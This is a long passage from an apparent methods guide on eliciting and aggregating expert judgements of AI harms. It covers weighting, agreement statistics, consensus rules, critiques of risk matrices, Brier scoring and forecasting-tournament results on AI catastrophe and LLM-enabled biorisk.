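Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", and it is even harder to apply to AI harms. Seed questions need known answers, and for many harms nobody has collected the data. Where good figures exist, the specialists have often read them, and anyone answering from home can look them up. Accuracy on questions about last year's chatbots may also be a poor guide to who understands the current ones.

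On a mixed panel, if most seed questions are about error rates, the engineers will do well and the child psychiatrist's answers will count for less, even on questions about children, where she knows the most. Each field would need its own seed questions and weights. Seed questions also can't test judgements about values.

Calleo warns against treating related questions as separate tests of an expert. To get enough questions, an assessor might ask for the number of self-harm alerts at each of ten schools in a city. If an exam scandal upsets pupils across the city, alerts rise at all ten, and an expert who failed to foresee that one event appears to be wrong ten times. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should fail. For three real panels, on political violence, terrorism and the oil market, he estimated that 18 to 21 related questions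 carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate varied with his assumptions.

The council could still write useful questions from unpublished data, such as the chatbot's test results or the number of pupils that another city's pilot referred to a counsellor. If the decision can wait, it could also ask for forecasts for the next three months. With only four or five such questions, the council should use them to spot panellists who are badly overconfident and otherwise keep the weights equal. With ten or more, it could report results with equal weights and with weights based on performance. Cooke and colleagues also advise against mailing a questionnaire to a large number of experts to quantify uncertainty. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings, which few assessments of AI risk could arrange for hundreds of people.

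### One vote per person or one per field

Equal weights per person can still produce a very unequal result. Say 17 specialists rate how severe it would be for a pupil if a classmate used an app to turn her photograph into a sexual image. On a scale from 1 to 5, the twelve engineers average 2.0, the three child-welfare specialists 4.5 and the two gender specialists 4.0. By head, the result is

$$\frac{12 \times 2.0 + 3 \times 4.5 + 2 \times 4.0}{17} = 2.7$$

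If each field counts equally, the average is (2.0 + 4.5 + 4.0)/3, or 3.5. Both figures come from the same ratings of the same app, but the lower one reflects how many engineers accepted the invitation.

Counting by head is right when all 17 people are equally good judges of the same question and their errors are independent. It is also right for a survey of what specialists think, if the panel matches the mix of specialists in the wider population. Counting by field is better when people in the same field tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the members of each field share an error of about one point, and each person adds an independent error of about one point. The typical error of the overall average is then 0.78 points by head and 0.66 by field. Without the shared errors, counting by head is more accurate (0.24 points against 0.32), because counting by field gives each of the two gender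 specialists six times the weight of an engineer.

Counting by field also requires the council to decide what a field is. If it merges the child-welfare and gender specialists into one field, the result drops from 3.5 to 3.15. If it divides child welfare into social work and psychology, each averaging 4.5, the result rises to 3.75. The council should define the fields before the answers arrive, and publish each field's average alongside the combined result.

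For many questions, neither average is appropriate because only experts in one field know the answer. If the engineers gave a 2.0 only because they have never met a victim, including their score makes the result worse, however the council weights it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* limited this problem by letting experts rate only the risks they knew about, but acknowledges that people may be especially worried about their own specialities.

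### Measuring agreement

A pooled figure doesn't show how closely the panellists agreed. For ratings of many items, such as a set of chatbot replies, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from GPT-5 and earlier models to people in serious mental distress. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so clinicians would probably agree more often about everyday ones.

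Two people who toss coins will also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. OpenAI gives percentages but no kappa, and the difference could be large. If clinicians called half the replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and 71% to 77% would mean a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they called only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28.

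The same post reports that automated tests scored the new model as 91% to 97% compliant with OpenAI's desired behaviour. The tests measure compliance with the company's written guidelines, which clinicians helped to review, and many clinicians might still reject a compliant reply.

Kappa in its basic form is for two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, copes with missing answers and can count a difference between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5:

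$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the set. For example, one clinician might rate three replies 1, 3 and 5, and another might rate them 2, 3 and 4. They agree exactly on only one reply. But the average squared difference is 0.67 between ratings of the same reply and 4 between any two of the six ratings, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. Both clinicians rank the replies in the same order, which may be all a developer needs to know.

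### Consensus rules

Kappa and alpha need several items, so they can't measure a panel's agreement on a single question. Delphi organisers use a consensus rule instead. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility on a five-point scale, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to equal it.

The study's methods section gives that rule, but a supplement sets the second threshold at 50%, and several chart captions include only the 90% requirement. These differences can change whether a panel counts as agreeing. Suppose 20 experts give one 2, four 3s, eleven 4s and four 5s. Then 95% are within one point of the median and 55% are on it, so they have a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section. With the 90% requirement alone, a panel split evenly between 3, 4 and 5 would also have a consensus.

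The team found consensus in 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree on who is highly vulnerable and disagree more about the middle of the scale. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the answers are 5, which already brings the panel close to meeting the second requirement. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee a similar concentration of answers.

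Saeri and colleagues did not apply the rule to the severity ratings. They report that the experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was, but the published averages don't show this. For dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes only the uncertainty in the average, not the range in which most experts answered. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise in the field answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points between individuals, so many must have answered far below 21.5% and some far above it.

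### Reporting a split panel

Before reporting a disagreement, the organisers should find out whether it concerns facts or values, which they can do by asking the panellists to assume the same facts. Suppose two panellists disagree about whether the chatbot should alert parents when a pupil mentions self-harm. The organisers could ask both to assume that one alert in 50 reaches a parent who is abusing the child. If the two now agree, they had been imagining different numbers, and the council can try to find out the real one. If they still disagree, they differ about how much danger to some children is acceptable in order to help others. More data won't settle that, and averaging their answers would produce a policy that neither supports.

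Many disagreements are partly about facts and partly about values. Whether a company that supplies computing power is responsible for harm caused by several AI systems interacting depends partly on what the company could have prevented, which is a factual question. As Saeri and colleagues note, it also depends on how much blame belongs to those further back in the chain of causes. For factual disputes that remain after a Delphi, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design a study that could show which of them is wrong.

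If the split remains, the report should describe it. With nine of the council's twelve panellists near 3% and three near 20%, the mean of about 7% matches nobody's view, and the median of 3% leaves out the minority altogether. The council would learn more from a paragraph like this:

> Nine panellists put the probability of a pupil needing hospital treatment at 2% to 4%, and three put it at 15% to 25%. The three have all worked on crisis helplines and expect most serious messages to arrive at night, when no staff will see them. The nine expect the filter to catch these messages, but nobody has tested it on messages written at night. The disagreement is about facts, and it remained after two rounds.

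The report should also state how many people answered, their fields, and how many left before the last round. A chart of the individual answers takes up little space and prevents most misreadings. If the panel is small, the organisers have to describe the minority's experience vaguely enough that nobody can identify its members.

The council can then check whether the split affects its decision. If it would pay for a counsellor on call at any risk above 1%, it should hire one, because all twelve panellists put the risk above that. If it would pay only at a risk above 10%, the decision depends on whether the three are right, and testing the filter on a few hundred night-time messages would be a better use of money than another round of questionnaires.

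## Turning ratings into risk scores

If the council has two dozen harms to consider and money for five safeguards, it will want to rank the harms. Assessors usually do this by turning each harm's ratings into a risk score, a single number computed from severity and probability. They often multiply the two ratings, or look up the combination in a risk matrix, a grid in which each cell has a colour from green (low risk) to red (high risk).

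### Severity times probability

Police forces can do both with INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024). INTERPOL is the international police organisation, and UNICRI is the United Nations' crime and justice research institute. The staff in charge of an AI project fill in the form themselves, consulting others where necessary. Each of its 24 items asks how likely a problem is and how serious its impact would be, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Multiplying the two gives the score:

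| Likelihood | Insignificant (1) | Limited (2) | Moderate (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (5) | 5 medium | 10 high | 15 extreme | 20 extreme | 25 extreme |
| Likely (4) | 4 medium | 8 high | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| Possible (3) | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 high | 12 high | 15 extreme |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 low | 4 medium | 6 medium | 8 high | 10 high |
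| Very unlikely (1) | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 medium | 5 medium |

A police force should accept only low risks and reduce the others until they are low. A severe or catastrophic harm always scores at least 4, which is too high to count as low, so the force can never accept the risk of one, however unlikely it is. That rule is defensible for grave harms, but the scoring also rules out some minor ones. A slight inconvenience that is very likely scores 5, the same as a very unlikely catastrophe.

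Some items also cover several harms. The examples in the item on inaccurate outputs include wrongful arrests and wasted police resources. Suppose wasted resources are very likely but have a limited impact (5 × 2 = 10), while a wrongful arrest is unlikely but severe (2 × 4 = 8). Both are high risks. But someone who thinks of wasted resources when rating likelihood and of wrongful arrests when rating impact gets 5 × 4 = 20, an extreme risk for which the recommended action may include discontinuing the system.

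Staff can also underrate a risk. The form defines "possible" as a fair chance of the event occurring, but gives no percentage or time span. A team that has spent two years on a project may therefore sincerely choose "unlikely" instead, which lowers the score for a catastrophic harm from 15 to 10.

### Adding the ratings

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a different formula to the Council of Europe in the work that led to HUDERIA. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, add the ratings:

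$$\text{risk index} = \underbrace{\text{gravity} + \text{people affected}}_{\text{severity}} + \text{likelihood}$$

Gravity is rated for the worst case, from 1 (minor or moderate harm) to 4 (catastrophic), and likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The number of people affected adds 0.5 points up to 10,000 people, 1 up to 100,000, 1.5 up to a million and 2 beyond that. A total of up to 5 is low risk, 5.5 or 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Severity, which combines gravity and the number of people affected, can contribute six points and likelihood only four, which reflects the priority human rights guidance gives to severity.

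Here is how the formula might score three harms from the council's benefit-fraud software, if between 10,001 and 100,000 people come into contact with it over the years:

| Harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An innocent family has to send in its documents again | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 (moderate) |
| A family wrongly loses its benefit and runs short of food | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 (high) |
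| A leak shows a violent man where his ex-partner lives | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 (moderate) |

The paperwork and the possibly fatal leak score the same. The number of people affected measures the reach of the whole system, so it is the same for every harm the system might cause. Severity gets its extra weight only from that number, so gravity and likelihood count equally when assessors compare harms from one system. The formula was meant to avoid this. If the assessors decide that the family's hunger is serious but temporary, its gravity drops to 2 and all three harms score 6.

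An example in the proposal also contradicts its tables. Leslie and colleagues write that a likely, serious harm from a system affecting at most 10,000 people is high risk, but under their tables it scores 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

These faults matter less than they would in a final verdict, because the score only determines how much scrutiny a project gets. Assessors consider reversibility later, together with the people affected. If a harm's total is moderate or higher but its likelihood is only 1, they also have to confirm the low likelihood with experts and stakeholders. This check would apply to the leak but not to the paperwork.

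The formula adds scores because the categories are roughly logarithmic. If each step on a scale stands for ten times as much, adding steps multiplies the underlying quantities, since log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*. In this formula, though, the steps on different scales don't match. Ten times as many people add half a point, so a full point corresponds to a hundredfold increase. For likelihood to follow the same rule, a "very likely" harm would have to be a million times as probable as an "unlikely" one. The researchers deliberately made the number of people a minor factor, and many rights specialists would approve, but the sum no longer approximates severity times probability.

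Mantelero's matrices keep a separate result for each right and treat the number of people differently. In a 2021 version that he wrote with Samantha Esposito, the number of people exposed counts towards likelihood, as Leslie and colleagues point out. If the ratings were added together, the total would be the same, but the difference matters to anyone who looks at severity first. A leak that endangers one woman gets a lower likelihood rating because it reaches so few people, but it keeps the top severity rating. The Council of Europe left the formula out of HUDERIA and lists calculations, matrices and rules as options.

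### Why the arithmetic misleads

On an ordinal scale, such as ratings from 1 to 5, a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" by "low severity". Replacing the words with 3 and 1 makes the multiplication possible, but the result still has no meaning.

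The choice of numbers and operation can even reverse a ranking. Take a very unlikely catastrophe (likelihood 1, impact 5) and an unlikely moderate harm (likelihood 2, impact 3):

| Method | Very unlikely catastrophe | Unlikely moderate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, with levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | **6** |
| Add, with the same numbers | **6** | 5 |
| Multiply, with levels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | **16** | 8 |

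The panel's judgements are the same in every row, and only the convention for converting them into scores differs. The organisers may have chosen that convention because the numbers looked neat.

Larger errors arise when one scale rises in equal steps and the other in multiples. Suppose a ministry divides probability into five bands of 20 percentage points. Its severity bands rise tenfold, from under 10 people harmed to 10–100, 100–1,000, 1,000–10,000 and more than 10,000. The panel then assesses two harms:

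| | Probability | People harmed | Score | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 85% (band 5) | 150 (band 3) | 15 | about 128 |
| Harm B | 15% (band 1) | 9,000 (band 4) | 4 | 1,350 |

Harm B would hurt over ten times as many people as Harm A on average, but it gets about a quarter of the score. With INTERPOL and UNICRI's cut-offs, A would be extreme and B medium. The score is the product of two ratings, and going from 150 to 9,000 people raises one rating only from 3 to 4, while going from 15% to 85% raises the other from 1 to 5.

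Krisper describes a similar reversal with oil leaks. A car that loses half a litre a week scores 6, and a plane that loses 100 litres every six months scores 4. The car loses 26 litres a year and the plane loses 200. Krisper puts the car's yearly loss at about 100 litres, which understates how misleading the scores are.

One fix is to make both scales logarithmic and add the ratings. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that such a matrix better separates hazards of very different sizes. If the ministry's probability bands also rose tenfold at each step, with 10–100% at the top, both harms would get 5 for probability. Their totals would be 8 and 9, which ranks them correctly, although the probability scale would no longer distinguish 15% from 85%.

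A panel that has already estimated numbers doesn't need bands. Krisper recommends working with ranges throughout. A computer draws thousands of random values from each range, combines them and calculates how often the total exceeds a given level. The council could then compare the result with a limit it has set, such as at most a 5% chance that more than 20 pupils need medical care. This works well for hospital visits but is much harder for a loss of privacy, which has no natural unit.

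### Cox's critique and the case for sorting

In the best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. When the more frequent hazards are also the milder ones, a matrix can do worse than chance. Many lists of AI harms probably follow this pattern, ranging from near-certain nuisances to rare disasters.

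Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like to be at least roughly reliable. At minimum, every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why red and green cells can then never share an edge. On a matrix with probability on the vertical axis and impact on the horizontal axis, equally large risks lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a larger impact has to go with a smaller probability. If a red cell were directly above a green one, the curve through the middle of their shared edge would pass through both cells. Risks in the green cell that lie above the curve would then be larger than risks in the red cell that lie below it.

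Two further conditions are that small changes must not turn green straight into red, and that equal risks should get the same colour as far as a grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

The theorem is a good argument against equal bands but a poor template for a matrix of AI harms, because its result is hard to apply to grave ones. If the three rows divide probability equally, the bottom row covers everything up to 33%. A 30% chance of the worst possible outcome would then be rated green, which no council would accept if that outcome were a child's death.

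In *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017), the risk consultant Julian Talbot defends matrices as a way to set relative priorities. He writes that a risk in the top ten needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth. Deciding how to spend the money is a separate task for the risk manager. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* likewise describes the matrix as a screening tool that helps to decide what to deal with first. Talbot adds that the discussion around a matrix is sometimes more useful than the rating.

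In 2017 Talbot also thought that adding the ratings would give the same priorities as multiplying them, but the example above of the catastrophe and the moderate harm shows otherwise. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, concedes that multiplying likelihood by consequence "sets them up to fail". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Talbot helped to build software that produces risk matrices and Krisper's research group is developing a quantitative tool. Cox found little research on whether matrices improve actual decisions, and Talbot found little on the benefits of matrices.

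The sorting defence is reasonable if the sorting is right, but in the ministry's example the harm that would hurt more people landed two categories lower. Sorting also requires people to use the whole scale. Talbot cites a finding by the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard that 75% of the scores in a set of information-technology projects were 3 or 4. On the police form, ratings of 3 and 4 can only produce scores of 9, 12 or 16, so nearly everything would be high or extreme. Talbot replies that most real risks belong in the middle, because organisations have usually dealt with likely disasters already and don't list trivial ones. That may be true of an established company, but a police force trying out a new AI system hasn't had time to remove the worst risks.

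A matrix for sorting can work better when it is used as in weather forecasting. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a method for issuing warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. In their example, a forecaster gives the probability that a day's rain in Sydney will exceed each of three thresholds: 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm. Each probability falls into a cell with a warning colour, and the most serious colour determines the warning. A 66% chance of more than 100 mm counts as "likely" and contributes to an orange warning.

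Severity scales for AI harms can easily hide a high overall risk by splitting it across categories. Asking for the probability of harm at or above each level avoids this error. Suppose a forecaster gives moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each. If a warning requires at least 10% in a single category, the forecaster issues none, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. An 11% chance of moderate rain, with no chance of anything worse, would trigger a warning. The council should therefore ask for the probability that at least one pupil needs medical care, then at least ten, then at least 100.

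Taggart and Wilke also criticise a matrix that the UK Met Office uses, in which some cells in the lowest probability row carry a yellow warning. Taken literally, this would put the country under a permanent warning, because severe weather is always possible. The police matrix has the same problem, because any system that could conceivably cause a catastrophe is always at least a medium risk. Setting a lower limit for "very unlikely", such as one in 10,000, would solve this. The weather service's ability to score its forecasts against actual rainfall is harder to copy, because the council may wait years for enough cases to check its colours.

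### Objections peculiar to rights

A risk score may be the wrong tool for assessing harm to human rights, even if it is calculated correctly. Leslie and colleagues maintain that risks to rights cannot be reduced to a quantified cost-benefit analysis. Benefits to many people don't make up for harm to one person's rights.

Yet benefits do have a place in rights law. A state may limit some rights, such as privacy, if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate, but the ban on torture allows no exceptions. To test necessity, the council has to find out whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim, which it can't do by subtracting a harm score from a benefit score. A system's benefits can outweigh its risks even when its use is incompatible with human rights, so the Council of Europe has assessors consider both questions.

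Lawmakers also make trade-offs. Mantelero observes that the EU's AI Act aims for "acceptable" risk, tolerating some side effects in return for the future benefits of innovation. A more accurate score won't persuade someone who considers that trade-off unfair.

A score can also make a legal limit look negotiable. On the first item of the police form, users rate how likely the project is to break the law and how much that would hurt people. An unlikely breach with an insignificant impact scores 2, which is low and therefore acceptable under the form's rule. INTERPOL and UNICRI qualify this rule with a note that the item must never override the duty to obey the law.

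Adding scores for different rights is also a problem because neither free speech nor privacy always outranks the other, so there is no fixed way to convert a score for one into a score for the other. Shorter lists of risks also tend to produce lower totals. And a project with a grave risk can have a lower total than one with only low risks. A police project that scores a low 3 on all 24 items totals 72, while one that scores 25 on a single item, which may mean a threat to somebody's life, and 1 on the other 23 totals only 48. The police form avoids these problems by never adding up the items. Leslie and colleagues use the highest single score to determine how carefully a team must proceed. That protects the person facing the gravest harm, but it treats a project with one high risk like a project with twelve, so the report should also include the number of high risks.

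Finally, a total doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose 40 of the fraud software's 56 wrongful suspensions fell on migrant women, the group it flagged most often in the city's test. A score based on the number of people harmed would be the same if the suspensions were spread evenly. The Council of Europe recommends judging each harm separately for each affected group, which would reveal the difference.

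### Alternatives to a single score

The simplest alternative is a profile, which keeps each harm's ratings separate, as the human-rights specialist did for the fraud software, and also records which group bears the harm. If one harm is at least as bad as another on every count and worse on at least one, it takes priority without any arithmetic. This rule rarely ranks all the harms. None of the fraud software's three harms is worse than another on every count, so the council still has to decide between them, but it can now see the trade-offs.

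Panellists can also compare harms in pairs. "Should the city deal with the leak or the wrongful suspensions first?" is easier to answer than "How severe is the leak from 1 to 5?", and panellists don't have to agree on what a 4 means. But *n* harms make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten harms and 276 for 24. The majority's choices may also form a cycle, with the leak ahead of the suspensions, the suspensions ahead of the paperwork and the paperwork ahead of the leak, even if each panellist is consistent. And a ranking doesn't show which of the harms, if any, are tolerable.

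Setting a threshold for a single harm prevents benefits to many pupils from outweighing one grave danger. The council could decide in advance not to launch the homework chatbot if the panel puts the chance of its advice causing a pupil's death above one in 10,000 a year. But estimates just above and just below the threshold lead to opposite decisions, even though the panel can't measure risk that precisely. A supplier could also split one harm into several that each stay under the threshold. Choosing the threshold is a political decision, so elected councillors should make it in public rather than leave it to the panel.

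Written judgement is the most flexible option. A panel might report that the leak is the gravest of the three harms, and that it is confident about the severity because shelters have seen such cases but not about the probability because nobody has audited who can open the city's files. A score of 6 leaves out all of this, so a reader couldn't tell from it that the obvious next step is to audit access. But written judgements are hard to compare across 24 harms, and a skilled writer can make a weak case sound strong. Using fixed headings, and numerical estimates where the panel has them, limits both problems.

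For the fraud software, the council could first apply thresholds to the few harms that no saving would justify, then write a profile of each of the others. If it can't deal with all of those, the panel can compare the leading candidates in pairs and give its reasons. A matrix may still help to shorten a very long list first, as long as both scales are logarithmic and nobody drops a grave harm just because the matrix colours it green.

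## How accurate expert panels are

Scores, profiles and thresholds all depend on the panel's estimates but don't show whether those estimates are accurate. To check that, researchers have to wait for the outcomes and compare them with the estimates. They have done this for a few groups of AI forecasters, with mixed results.

### Scoring a forecast

One thing to check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a counsellor gives 50 events a 20% chance each, about ten of them should happen. The Brier score grades each forecast separately and then takes the average:

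$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the stated probability, and o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 20%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A well-calibrated expert may still be unable to tell which cases are riskier. Suppose pupils at 20 of 100 schools need medical care after following a chatbot's advice. A counsellor who gave every school a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. A colleague gave 20 schools an 80% chance, and 16 of them had a case. She gave the other 80 a 5% chance, and four of them had a case. She is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.07, because she could tell which schools were more at risk.

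The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare harms from bad ones. Suppose one panellist puts the yearly chance of a death in a city at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. If there is one death in 100 cities that year, the first panellist was exactly right and the second was wrong by a factor of ten, yet their scores are almost the same, at 0.0099 and 0.00998. For the worst risks from AI, there aren't even 100 comparable cases to count. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the difficulty as slow feedback and a lack of good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome.

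Many other ratings have no outcome to compare them with. Researchers can check a forecast of "serious damage to democracy" only after agreeing on what counts as serious damage, and no outcome can prove a value judgement right or wrong.

When an outcome is vague, organisers sometimes ask panellists to predict what the panel itself will later decide about it. These predictions are easy to misreport as the probability of the outcome itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, made this mistake in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and had to correct it.

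### Experts and superforecasters on AI catastrophe

In 2022 the institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with proven forecasting records, mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. From June to October, participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for well-argued reasons.

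Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
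| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

After four months of discussion, the experts' figure for a catastrophe by 2100 was still almost six times the superforecasters'. One possible reason is that the experts expected powerful AI sooner. A follow-up survey tested this by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two groups' medians fell only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement concerned what such AI would do once it existed. Sceptical participants pointed to human defences and the difficulty of killing people in remote places. Worried participants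 replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once and that there are many possible routes, such as engineered pathogens.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who came closest. People who did well at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the experts, the top fifth put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all the experts. That top fifth was only five people, so their result is weak evidence that the lower figure is more credible. The superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting one another, as they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

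The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. When they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### The first answers come in

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

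| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but the questions amount to little more than one test, because the same rapid improvement in language models decided all of them. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both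 did far better than a sample of the educated public.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the whole group was considerably more accurate than a typical individual, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Where a council has data, it could therefore put a trend line next to its panel's estimate and ask panellists to explain any difference.

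Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show who is right about catastrophe. The experts' better guesses about test scores are not evidence for their 12% estimate of its likelihood. The next large set of answers is due in 2030.

One-year forecasts came closer on test scores but were less reliable on consequences such as revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Most had some experience in the field, but few had more than five years. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They expected the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

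They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up, so the medians had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The largest error was on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which could kill the most people, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's accuracy.

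### Biology: too slow on tests, too high on laboratory work

The institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

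Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also passed another of the study's thresholds, on long-form questions about biological threats.

The two risk figures can't both stand once the condition is true. An overall estimate is an average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. If q is the probability of the capability and r the risk without it, then

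$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q) \times r$$

Since r can't be negative, q can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%, although the equation need not hold exactly because these are group medians. The 0.3% estimate only made sense for someone who thought the capability unlikely. A health ministry that still quoted it after April 2025 would be using a figure whose main assumption had failed. But the ministry couldn't simply switch to 1.5%, because that figure depended on the experts being right that a good test score means real danger.

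A second project tested that link. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

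| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the novices were split evenly, about five succeeded in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that the models helped a little. But four successes would be very surprising if the true rate were 27%.

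The virologists knew the most about the work but were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The superforecasters were the most accurate. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

In one study, specialists predicted that AI would pass a test years later than it did, and in the other, they greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices. These errors push risk estimates in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. The trial with novices used models from summer 2025, and newer ones may help more. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said that a future trial in which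 models made novices five times as successful would raise it to 0.7%.

### The newest results from a standing panel

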